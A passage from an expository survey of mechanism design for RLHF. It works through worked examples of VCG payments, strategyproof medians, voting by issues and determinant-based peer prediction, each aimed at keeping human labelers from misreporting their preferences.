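Labeler 1 could report honestly and appeal by asking for an extra run in which medium answers are worth 2 to her. In the first case, that run finds long answers and the developer keeps them. In the second, it finds medium answers, which score worse than brief ones on her honest report, so the developer discards them. A cleverer lie might exist, so this isn't DSIC. But if she has studied only the algorithm and not the other people's appeals, and the developer allows the appeals enough computing time, she knows of no lie that would do better.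 For a language model, though, every appeal could require another training run.

### Learning costs from comparisons

Landolt and colleagues address the other gap, where people give comparisons and the planner has to infer their valuations. Their planner divides a task among households, such as cutting electricity use by a fixed total, and wants the lowest total cost. They assume that household $i$'s cost for an allocation $a$ is a weighted sum of $d$ known features,

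$$c_i(a)=\langle\theta_i,\phi_i(a)\rangle,$$

where the planner knows the features $\phi_i(a)$ but not the weights $\theta_i$. The household answers $K$ questions of the form "would you prefer $a$ or $a'$?", and its honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

First, the planner chooses the questions. A question can reveal the weights only through the difference in features, $x=\phi_i(a)-\phi_i(a')$. D-optimal design picks the mix of questions $\pi$ that maximises

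$$\log\det\sum_x\pi(x)\,xx^{\top}.$$

A larger determinant means the weights consistent with the answers fill a smaller volume. The mix of questions that maximises the determinant also minimises the largest uncertainty about any comparison, by a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz. This mix needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different questions, however many allocations there are.

This criterion ignores how predictable the answers are. With one feature, it always picks the widest comparison. Suppose a household's cost is 0.2 times the square of the energy it gives up. If the household must choose between giving up 5 kWh and giving up nothing, it chooses nothing 99.3% of the time, so its answers provide little information about the exact weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing 3.2 kWh with nothing would be about 2.5 times as informative, but the planner would need to know the weight already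 to work this out.

Next, the planner estimates each household's weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make its answers most probable. Each estimate uses only that household's own answers. Otherwise, household 1 could affect its own payment by giving answers that change how much household 2 appears to lose.

Finally, the planner chooses the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost and pays each household what it saves the others. Suppose two households must cut $a_1 + a_2 = 10$ kWh between them, at costs of $0.2a_1^2$ and $0.3a_2^2$. The best split is 6 and 4, which costs them 7.2 and 4.8. Without household 1, household 2 would have to cut all 10 kWh at a cost of 30. Household 1 therefore receives 30 − 4.8 = 25.2 and has a utility of 25.2 − 7.2 = 18.

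The formula Landolt and colleagues give differs slightly from this one. It compares the others' cost with the lowest cost they could have under any feasible allocation, including one where household 1 does all the work, so no household would ever receive money. Their proof that honest households don't lose depends on the version used here, which leaves household 1 out of the comparison.

### How much room is left for lying

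Suppose household 1 answers honestly, but by chance the planner estimates its weight as 0.3 instead of 0.2. The split becomes 5 and 5. Household 1 receives 30 − 7.5 = 22.5, bears a cost of 5 and has a utility of 17.5. If it had foreseen the error, it could have gained 0.5 by adjusting its answers to offset the error.

This is the only kind of gain the mechanism leaves. The household wants to minimise its true cost plus the others' estimated costs, while the planner minimises its estimated cost plus the others' estimated costs. A lie can therefore gain at most the error in the estimated difference between two allocations' costs. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this error is no more than a bound $\epsilon_K(\delta)$ of order

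$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. To halve the possible gain, the planner must ask about four times as many questions. An honest household's utility is at least $-\epsilon_K(\delta)$, and if all $N$ households are honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most $N\epsilon_K(\delta/N)$. The guarantee about honest utility also assumes that some allocation costs nobody anything, because comparisons can't reveal a cost that is the same under every option.

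In the repeated version, the planner alternates between asking questions and using the answers. Stage $s$ has $K$ rounds of questions followed by about $\tfrac56K\sqrt{s}$ rounds of VCG allocations. With $K=100$, the first stage has 83 allocation rounds and the hundredth has 833. In the question rounds, each household gets a fixed payment large enough to cover any possible cost, so its answers don't affect what it earns in them.

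Over $T$ rounds, the total gain from lying and the total welfare loss both grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$. The schedule balances the loss from spending about $T^{2/3}$ rounds on questions against the loss from estimation error, which is about $T^{-1/3}$ in each remaining round and so also totals about $T^{2/3}$. The average loss per round halves when the process runs eight times as long.

Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, proved that a related measure of regret must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, even if everyone is honest. They studied numerical feedback, so their result suggests but doesn't prove that Landolt and colleagues' rate is close to the best possible.

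More questions don't help if the model of how people answer is wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the planner infers how much a household cares from how consistently it answers. Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows how decisive each household is, meaning how consistently it answers at a given strength of preference. Suppose household 1 is 1.5 times as decisive as the planner thinks. The planner will estimate its weight as 0.3 however many questions the household answers, and the household can gain 0.5 by answering more erratically than it would if it were truthful.

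One proposal is to measure decisiveness by offering a household the same allocation with two different payments and counting how often it takes the larger one. People rarely choose less money by mistake, so this test could make households look far more decisive about heating schedules than they are.

### The electricity simulation

Landolt and colleagues tested the one-shot version on simulated households that adjust their heating and cooling when the grid needs 15 kWh of flexibility. A household's discomfort is a weighted sum of the squared adjustments in its rooms, with random weights between 0.1 and 0.5 dollars per squared kWh. Each household has 15 options, so there are 225 possible comparisons.

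One household answered as if its weights were higher or lower than they were. The table shows the most it gained in any run with 1,000 questions. The alternative, pay-as-bid, pays each household its own estimated cost.

| Shift in claimed weights | Largest gain, pay-as-bid | Largest gain, VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

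Overstating costs was clearly profitable under pay-as-bid, and VCG payments removed most of that gain. The simulation tested only four simple lies, though the theorem covers every possible lie. The simulated households also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

Real people would have trouble answering 1,000 questions. A household with three rooms needs at most six different comparisons, so it would see each one about 167 times. The method relies on a fresh, partly random answer every time, so someone who remembered and repeated her last answer would look far more decisive than she is.

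### From households to labelers

Labelers share one language model, while the households divide a task between them. The theorems let a household's cost depend on the whole allocation, which makes this difference less serious. Labelers also compare single answers rather than whole models, which is enough if a labeler values a model by the average reward of its answers, as Sun and colleagues assume.

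The standard RLHF pipeline would need other changes too. It fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, whereas this method needs a separate estimate for each labeler. The method also needs a list of features that captures what each labeler cares about, and the list must be short because with 1,000 features the theorem requires more than 500,500 comparisons from each labeler. Finally, the planner must find the exact minimum of the estimated total cost, which is reasonable to require when splitting 15 kWh among households but not when training a language model.

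### Errors in the reward models

Groups that submit whole reward models avoid most of these problems, but the provider may still use slightly wrong versions of them, for example because it estimates average rewards from a sample of outputs. In Theorem 4.12, Sun and colleagues prove that if these errors are independent across groups and never larger than $\varepsilon$ for any output, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by lying about its reward model.

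To see why, let $S(m)$ be the group's true valuation of model $m$ plus the rest of the provider's objective. Under Sun and colleagues' payments, the group's utility is $S(m)$ minus a term it can't affect. The provider maximises $\hat S(m)$, which uses the inaccurate reward model. An average of errors no larger than $\varepsilon$ is itself no larger than $\varepsilon$, so $S$ and $\hat S$ differ by at most $w\varepsilon$ for every model. If $\hat m$ is the model the provider picks and $m^*$ is the best one for the group, then

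$$S(\hat m)\ge\hat S(\hat m)-w\varepsilon\ge\hat S(m^*)-w\varepsilon\ge S(m^*)-2w\varepsilon.$$

No lie can get the group more than $S(m^*)$, so honesty costs it at most $2w\varepsilon$.

In the earlier two-hospital example, Hospital 1 has two doctors who value brief answers at 1 and long ones at 0.5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the hospital can gain at most 0.2 by lying, and the actual gain is much smaller. In the worst case for Hospital 1, the provider uses 0.95 and 0.55 in place of these values, and the share of brief answers falls from 50% to 45%. This lowers $S$ by only 0.005, because $S$ is nearly flat around its maximum.

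The theorem uses the largest error over all possible outputs, and reward models can be badly wrong about unusual text. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the bound equals the highest value the group could place on any model and is almost uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the provider maximises $\hat S$ exactly. If training falls short by up to $\eta$, the same steps give a bound of $2w\varepsilon+\eta$.

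### An extra training run for each participant

Each group pays the difference between how well the others would do under the best model without the group and how well they do under the final model. The provider has already trained the final model, but finding the best model without the group takes another full training run for each group. Five groups would require six runs in total, and 1,000 separate labelers would require 1,001.

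Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is to compare the final model only with checkpoints, the versions developers usually save during training. This needs no further training, and payments can't be negative because the final model is one of the candidates. But a group's report affects which checkpoints exist, so truthful reporting is no longer strictly a dominant strategy. Sun and colleagues argue that the report's effect on the checkpoints is complicated enough to make manipulation difficult in practice.

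The other shortcut is to retrain without the group but stop early. DSIC still holds as long as the stopping point doesn't depend on the group's report, because the group then can't influence that run. But the other groups may do better under the final model than under the partly trained one, in which case the provider has to pay the group.

Suppose Hospital 2 now has four doctors, who value long answers at 1 and brief ones at 0.5. Training starts with half of the answers brief. If Hospital 1 is honest, the share of brief answers falls steadily to 27%. Without Hospital 1, it would fall to 12%. If Hospital 1 claims that long answers are worth nothing to it, the share stays at 50%.

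| How the provider finds the comparison model | Payment if honest | Utility if honest | Payment if lying | Utility if lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.083 | 1.186 | 0.434 | 1.066 |
| Checkpoints | 0 | 1.269 | 0 | 1.500 |
| Retraining that stops at 35% brief | −0.097 | 1.366 | 0.254 | 1.246 |

With the checkpoint shortcut, Hospital 1 gains 0.231 from a very simple lie. Every checkpoint falls between the starting model and the final one, and none is better for Hospital 2 than the final model, so Hospital 1 pays nothing whether or not it lies. The shortcut may therefore be easier to manipulate than Sun and colleagues expect.

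With early stopping, telling the truth yields a payoff 0.120 higher than the lie does, the same margin as with full retraining. But the provider pays 0.097 to Hospital 1 for a report that makes the rest of the objective worse.

Choosing from a list of models fixed in advance, like the blends in Sun and colleagues' main experiment, avoids the extra runs. The provider scores every model on the list with every group's reward model, then calculates all the payments from those scores. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy if the scores are accurate, but the model everyone gets can be no better than the best one on the list.

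## The case for truthfulness without payments

Under an externality charge, an honest labeler owes money whenever she pulls the model away from what the others want. And the charge keeps her honest only if the developer has correctly guessed how her losses grow as the model moves away from her ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues want to avoid charging anyone by choosing an aggregation rule under which lying doesn't help a labeler.

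In a majority vote between two styles of answer, a labeler already does best by voting truthfully, even without payments, and she only needs to know which style she likes better. This can fail when a third style is possible.

### What voting theory rules out

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that the only strategyproof rule for picking a single winner from people's rankings is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed person's favourite. The theorem applies when at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking.

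Letting the rule use chance helps only a little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategyproof rule based on rankings and chance is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either consults a single person or chooses between two options fixed in advance. If the rule must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws a person using fixed probabilities and picks her favourite.

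These theorems matter for RLHF because the loss function, which training minimises, acts as what An and Du call a hidden ballot box.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when labelers make payments, because it requires that people may hold any ranking of the outcomes. With payments, an outcome is a style together with a bill. Every labeler prefers style A with no bill to style A with a bill of 4, so nobody holds the opposite ranking.

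A rule without payments has to escape some other way. Usually this means assuming something about labelers' preferences over the models themselves.

### One labeler against ten

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each of $k$ labelers compares $n$ pairs of answers chosen in advance. Each answer has $d$ features, such as accuracy and length. Labeler $i$'s reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with private weights $\theta_i$. She wants the trained model's answers to have a high average reward by her weights, and the developer wants that reward, averaged across all labelers, to be high.

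One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, comes close to adding up the labelers' estimated weights when there is plenty of data. Suppose it must choose between these two answers:

| | Accuracy | Political slant | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

Ten of the eleven labelers care only about accuracy, and labeler 1 cares only about slant, each with a weight of 1. If everyone is honest, A wins by 9.9 to 0.1. But if labeler 1 claims to care only about formality, with a weight of 10, B wins by 9.95 to 9.9. She gains 0.1 and the others lose 9.9, so an externality charge of 9.9 would have deterred her. This is a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, in which her gain can be arbitrarily small while the damage approaches its maximum.

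The example depends on letting her claim a weight ten times anyone else's. A developer could rescale everyone's weights to the same overall length, but the method still wouldn't be strategyproof. In another example, labeler 1 cares only about the first feature of an answer and labeler 2 cares only about the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both labelers report truthfully, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, B wins, and after rescaling it still wins by 0.53 to 0.5.

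### Why a guarantee can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method performs $k$ times worse than the best model, so if the best model gives labelers an average reward of about 1, the strategyproof method loses at least $(k-1)/k$ of it.

The proof gives each answer its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method then becomes a strategyproof voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only two possibilities. One is that the method always follows the same labeler. Suppose she values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while nine other labelers value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total value of 1 instead of 9.99. The other is that the method can pick from at most two of the answers, even if every labeler prefers a third.

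More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. More labelers don't help either, because the ratio gets worse as $k$ grows. If everyone's values run from 0 to 1, following one labeler's preferences guarantees a $1/k$ share of the best total, and in the worst case the developer gets no more than that from a strategyproof panel.

The result is less secure for methods that use chance. The preprint's proof treats every rule that consults a single labeler as a dictatorship, but a rule that picks a labeler at random and tosses a coin between her two favourites is strategyproof without being a dictatorship. In the proof's example, everyone ranks the same compromise second, so this rule would pick the compromise half the time. The bound holds again for rules that use only rankings if the example instead places the compromise below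 many other answers that everyone values almost as highly. Rules that also use how strongly labelers feel are harder to analyse. According to Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, nobody has yet found an explicit description of all the strategyproof ones.

### The median of opinions on a line

The bound depends on labelers being able to rank the answers in any order. When the outcome is a single number, such as the pooled probability of one of two answers, it is often reasonable to assume labelers have single-peaked preferences. This means each labeler has an ideal value and, of two values on the same side of it, prefers the closer one.

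The median is then strategyproof. In the earlier panel, with opinions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the median is 0.2. Labeler 1 can't raise it by reporting 0.7 or 1 instead of 0.6, because the middle report stays the same. Reporting less than 0.2, if it had any effect, would move the median further from her ideal. The same reasoning works for any odd number of labelers and any reports by the others.

The developer needs much less information for this guarantee than for the charge. The charge gave labeler 1 a reason to lie if she cared more than the developer assumed or had no stake in the model, but the median gives her no reason to lie in either case.

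Using the median avoids payments but gives the group a worse result, at least if losses are squared gaps. The total squared loss is 0.160 at the median, which is 0.053 more than the 0.107 at the mean, which the charge made safe from misreporting.

How much the developer gives up by using the median depends on how labelers' losses grow with distance from their opinions. If a labeler's loss is the distance itself, the median has the lowest total loss (0.4 against 0.533 for the mean), so the developer gives up nothing. If her loss is the squared distance, the mean has the lowest total, and the median's total exceeds it by $k$ times the squared distance between the mean and the median. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so its total squared loss is at most twice the minimum. If opinions follow a bell curve, the median and mean estimate the same value, but the median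 needs about 57% more labelers to match the mean's precision.

The developer can sometimes reduce the total squared loss further by adding phantom reports, which are fixed numbers announced in advance and counted with the real ones. The table compares the losses for two panels.

| Rule | Opinions 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Opinions 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.107 | 0.327 |
| Median | 0.160 | 0.490 |
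| Median with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.107 | 0.357 |

With the first panel, the phantom at 1/3 happens to equal the mean, so the loss disappears. With the second, the loss falls by about four-fifths. Labelers still can't gain by lying, because a phantom is another report that they can't change.

Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, credits Hervé Moulin with showing in 1980 that medians with phantoms are essentially the only strategyproof rules that ask only for ideal points, treat everyone alike and never pick a value that everyone would be happy to change. The developer has less freedom when labelers report a range, such as 0.1 to 0.3, instead of a single number. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that an efficient strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike must then be the plain median, and that no such rule exists for an even number of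 people.

### More than one dimension

With several features, a developer can take the median of each one separately, a rule called the coordinate-wise median. Jia studied the case where each person has an ideal point and wants the outcome as close to it as possible. The total distance from the coordinate-wise median to people's ideal points is never more than $\sqrt{6\sqrt3-8}$ (about 1.55) times the minimum, however many people or dimensions there are. For three or more people, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a lower worst-case ratio.

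Treating people unequally can do slightly better in a small group. With four people, counting one person's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio to 1.41, while no plain coordinate-wise median gets below 1.48 in three or more dimensions. But Jia proved that for any fixed number of dimensions, this advantage disappears as the group grows.

A worst case of 1.55 is far better than one of $k$, but it requires much stronger assumptions. Jia's setting assumes that a person's ideal point determines how she ranks every outcome, and that every point in the space is a possible outcome. The second assumption fails even when labelers report probabilities for only three answers. If three labelers report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median for each answer is 0, and (0, 0, 0) isn't a valid set of probabilities because it doesn't sum to 1.

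### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Labelers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model don't report ideal points. They compare answers, and the developer has to infer their weights. The proposed algorithm does this in five steps:

1. Find the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each labeler's weights from her $n$ choices.
2. Draw a confidence set $C_i$ around the estimate, large enough to contain her reported weights with high probability. Its radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.
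3. Pick one set of weights from every labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Collect all the medians that could arise this way in a set $\mathscr C$.
4. Score each possible model $\pi$ by its lowest reward under any weights in $\mathscr C$.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

If $z_\pi$ is the list of average features of model $\pi$'s answers, the last two steps amount to

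$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta\in\mathscr C}\;\langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle.$$

Taking the minimum is the pessimistic part. It prevents the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because of estimation errors.

The median protects against lies only under the further assumption that the possible values of $z_\pi$ form a hyperrectangle (a box with any number of dimensions), so the developer can set each feature of the model's answers to any level in its range without affecting the others. With exact estimates, the best model then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. The training problem therefore splits into $d$ separate yes-or-no votes, one for each feature. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out honest voting with only two options, and a labeler who wants more of a feature can't help herself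 by asking for less.

Real features often conflict. Suppose answers can be thorough or brief but not both, and the developer picks whichever has the higher median weight.

| | Thorough | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Labeler 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Labeler 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The answers are brief if everyone is honest, but if labeler 1 claims a weight of 10 on thoroughness, the median weight on thoroughness rises to 6 and she gets the thorough answers she prefers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model can combine people's judgements in a desirable way without the trained model inheriting that property.

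### The two bounds

When the developer has to estimate the weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof, even with the box. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain no more by misreporting than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the features of all the models the developer might choose. Suppose there is one feature, which the model can raise or lower by up to 1. If her pairs of answers differ by 1 in this feature, $\kappa_i$ is 1. If they differ by 0.1, $\kappa_i$ is 10, and she needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. She can't affect $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the pairs she sees and not on how she answers.

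As labelers answer more questions, the bound shrinks at the same rate as the one for Landolt and colleagues' estimated VCG payments. Its constant can be large, though, because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward a labeler can give. That factor is about 5 when the largest reward is 1 and about 150 when it is 5.

Labelers' remaining temptation to misreport comes from estimation errors. A labeler who only weakly likes a feature answers inconsistently, so the developer may conclude that she dislikes it. Exaggerating her liking makes her answers more consistent and this mistake less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration is harmless, and they prove the same welfare bound for labelers who do it as for honest ones.

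That bound limits how far the chosen model's average reward can fall below the best possible. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\kappa^*,$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the labelers' comparisons cover the best model alone. The first term is the cost of using a median in place of a mean, and the second is the cost of estimating the weights. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the number of questions per labeler has to grow faster than $k^2$. Going from 10 labelers to 100 would take about 100 times as many answers from each of them to keep the second term from growing.

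The first term also needs a condition that the preprint omits. Its proof relies on a lemma stating that the median of many labelers' weights approaches their mean if the labelers are drawn independently from the same population and extreme weights are rare. The lemma holds if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but it can fail if they are skewed. Suppose a third of labelers put a weight of 5 on formality and the rest put −2. The mean is 1/3, so formal answers give the highest average reward. But the median is −2, so the method will choose informal answers even if the developer recruits many more labelers.

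### Voting on one choice at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues don't need the box, because they consider a model that only ever chooses between two options at a time. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the two options in choice $z$, $q_z$ how often that choice comes up, and $p_z$ the probability that the model picks the first option. They define the model's impact as

$$\psi=\sum_z q_z\big(p_z-\tfrac12\big)\alpha_z.$$

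A labeler's benefit from the model, compared with tossing a coin for every choice, is the inner product of her weights with this vector, $\langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle$. Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters, but in impact space it is a weighted sum to which each choice contributes separately.

This allows a separate vote on every choice, a method called voting by issues. The developer uses a labeler's reported weights only to work out which option that labeler prefers. The voting rule can be majority vote or any other rule under which an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. Lying about a choice can then never improve the model's decision on it for the liar, so truth is a dominant strategy. Random dictatorship is a special case in which an option's probability equals its share of the vote. A single model can usually reproduce random dictatorship's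 effects on everyone's welfare, because the randomness in the model's own choices can replace the lottery over labelers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that ordinary RLHF comes close to this rule. If training and deployment involve the same mix of choices, the fitted model has the same impact as drawing a labeler at random for each choice and doing what that labeler would do. When labelers always choose the option they prefer, this procedure is a form of voting by issues, so it is strategyproof.

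This result differs from the finding that RLHF works like a Borda count, which people can manipulate, because it assumes the developer uses the scores differently. In the earlier example, the two labelers who preferred B could make it win by falsely choosing C over A if the developer always gives the answer with the highest score. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the model picks between two answers with the probabilities that the scores imply. The same lie then raises C's overall share of wins at A's expense and leaves B's unchanged, which makes the two labelers worse off. Developers usually train models toward high-scoring answers, so their result applies to the fitting stage of RLHF better than to the final model.

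The case for truthfulness without payments also fails when labelers are inconsistent. A labeler who prefers an answer by one point would honestly pick it 73% of the time. If she always picks it, she more than doubles her influence on that choice, from 0.23 above an even split to 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF is open to such manipulation. RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule only as labelers become perfectly consistent, when they can no longer exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option and can lie only about which one they prefer.

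### What happens to strong preferences

Those who favour payments object that these rules achieve honesty by ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose one labeler prefers option A by 100 points and ten others prefer B by 1 point each. A is better by 90 points in total, but a majority vote picks B, and a random dictatorship picks A only one time in eleven, less often than a coin toss would. VCG would pick A and charge the first labeler 10. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a random dictatorship can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

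Another of their results helps explain why this is hard to fix. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person her favourite item from a menu that she can't change, although the menu may depend on what others report. VCG also offers a menu, but with prices. Without prices, someone who values A at 100 and someone who values it at 1 both take it, but at a price of 10 only the first person does.

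A menu without prices can still show what a labeler cares about most. Suppose each labeler may push the model's impact a distance of 1 in any direction, and the model can achieve the total of all their pushes. A labeler with weights of 3 on tone and 4 on length gets the most value by pushing 0.6 on tone and 0.8 on length, which is worth 5 to her, compared with 4 for pushing only on length. She therefore reports the relative importance of the two features honestly. But a labeler with weights of 30 and 40 would make the same push, so their choices don't show which of them cares more overall.

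This matters more when minorities with strong preferences often face nearly indifferent majorities. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They estimated each person's weights, then calculated how various rules would affect everyone. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, and the calculation described the responses by 15 features. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which way to decide and differed in how strongly they felt, so ignoring strength rarely changed the decision.

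Some people in the chatbot data would still have been better off with a coin toss than with random dictatorship, but this was also true of the rule that maximised total welfare. The calculation treats the estimated weights as people's true preferences, so it measures how much welfare random dictatorship loses when everyone reports honestly and doesn't test whether they would report honestly.

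## The case for paying for informative answers

Externality charges and voting rules deal with labelers who want to steer the model. But a person hired to compare a few hundred pairs of answers may never use the model or care how it turns out. She wants to earn her pay with as little effort as possible. If most labelers are like her, the developer mainly needs a way to reward them for reading the answers and judging them honestly.

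### What a flat wage and an externality charge reward

Suppose the developer pays 10 for each batch of questions, whatever the labeler reports. If she has no stake in the model, honest reporting is at least as good for her as any other report, so the wage is trivially DSIC. Clicking at random is also a dominant strategy, for the same reason. If reading the batch takes time and effort she values at 4, she nets 6 by reading and 10 by clicking at random. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, points out that flat pay may lead some people to answer many questions without trying to be accurate.

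An externality charge doesn't fix this. A labeler with no stake owes least when she reports the average of the others' reports, so she will read the answers only if that helps her guess the average. Reading is worth something to a labeler with a stake, but not much. Suppose a panel of 100 uses Park and colleagues' charge with squared gaps. Reading would tell her whether her opinion is 0.2 or 0.6, which she thinks are equally likely. If she doesn't read, her best report is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 either way. By the earlier formula, that error costs her 0.0004, so reading is worth only that much to her.

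A developer could pay for accuracy by checking a sample of reports against an answer key. But there is no answer key for "which response do you prefer?", the example in the lecture slides *Elicit Comparison*.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction uses other people's reports in place of an answer key. In the simplest version, two labelers compare the same pairs of answers, and each earns 1 per pair when their choices match. Suppose that labelers who read carefully agree 80% of the time, and that each prefers the first answer half the time. A labeler whose partner reads and reports honestly averages 0.8 per pair by doing the same, 0.5 by always choosing the first answer, and 0.2 by reversing her preferences. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. But always choosing the first answer is also an equilibrium, and it earns both labelers more, because they match every time and get 1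 per pair without reading anything.

Paying for agreement also penalises a labeler who knows she is in the minority. If she notices that a confident answer is false but expects most people to miss the error, she earns more by choosing the false answer.

Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. By Kong's account, Miller and colleagues designed the first peer prediction mechanism, in which honesty is a strict equilibrium, but the designer has to know in advance how people's answers are related. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum works without that knowledge, but it requires an unlimited number of participants, each of whom must also forecast the others' answers. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh gave people several similar questions instead of one. Their mechanism makes honesty pay more than answering without information, but it handles only questions with two possible answers and assumes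 that people's honest answers tend to agree. Later mechanisms dropped these restrictions by learning from the data how the answers are related, so their strongest guarantees are exact only with infinitely many questions.

### The determinant payment

Kong's mechanism, called Determinant based Mutual Information (DMI), needs no such learning. Two labelers answer the same questions, each with $C$ possible answers. The developer needs at least $2C$ shared questions and splits them into two halves with at least $C$ in each. For each half, she fills in a $C\times C$ matrix, in which row $c$, column $c'$ counts the questions on which labeler 1 answered $c$ and labeler 2 answered $c'$. Each labeler's payment is the product of the two determinants,

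$$\det M_1\cdot\det M_2.$$

With more than two labelers, each one's payment is the sum of these products over all the others.

For questions with two possible answers, four shared questions are enough. Suppose the labelers report as follows:

| | Half 1: question 1 | Half 1: question 2 | Half 2: question 3 | Half 2: question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | First | Second | Second | First |
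| Labeler 2 | First | Second | Second | First |

In each half, both labelers chose "first" once and "second" once, on the same questions, so

$$M_1=M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of a $2\times2$ matrix is the product of its main diagonal minus the product of the other diagonal. Both determinants here are 1, and each labeler earns 1. If labeler 2 had answered "second" to question 4, the first column of $M_2$ would be (0, 0) and the second (1, 1), so its determinant and the payment would be zero. If she had reversed her answers to questions 3 and 4, the determinant of $M_2$ would be −1, and each labeler would owe 1.

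Suppose that, on any question, two honest labelers both prefer the first answer with probability 0.4, both prefer the second with probability 0.4, and disagree in each direction with probability 0.1. A half with two questions has a determinant of 1 with probability $2\times0.4\times0.4=0.32$ and −1 with probability $2\times0.1\times0.1=0.02$, so its determinant averages 0.3. The halves contain different questions, so their determinants are independent and the payment averages $0.3^2=0.09$.

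The payment is noisy, and an honest labeler gets nothing 88% of the time. If the developer multiplies payments by 100 to make the average 9, she earns 100 on about one batch in ten and owes 100 on about one in 78. The developer can cover these losses with a flat wage.

### Why garbling lowers the expected payment

Let $V$ be the matrix of joint probabilities of labeler 1's true preference (rows) and labeler 2's report (columns). Let $S$ be the matrix for labeler 1's reporting rule, whose entry in row $a$, column $b$ is the probability that she reports $a$ when she prefers $b$. If she reports honestly, $S$ is the identity matrix. Whatever rule she uses, the matrix of joint probabilities of the two labelers' reports is $SV$.

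Kong proved that the average determinant of a half is a constant times $\det(SV)$. The constant is the number of ways to choose $C$ different questions from that half in order, which is 2 in the example. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so if $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the constants for the two halves,

$$\text{expected payment}=k_1k_2\,(\det S)^2(\det V)^2.$$

Labeler 1 controls only $S$. With two possible answers, $\det S$ is the probability that she reports "first" when she prefers the first answer, minus the probability that she reports "first" when she prefers the second, so it lies between −1 and 1. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) shows that the same bound holds for larger matrices. Each column of $S$ is a list of probabilities that sum to 1, so its length as a vector is at most 1, and the absolute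 value of a determinant can't exceed the product of its columns' lengths.

Her squared determinant is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 when she reports honestly. Labeler 2's reporting rule affects only $V$, so honesty gives labeler 1 the highest expected payment whatever rule labeler 2 follows.

| Labeler 1's rule | $\det S$ | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.0900 |
| Reverses one answer in five at random | 0.6 | 0.0324 |
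| Reads half the questions and tosses a coin for the rest | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
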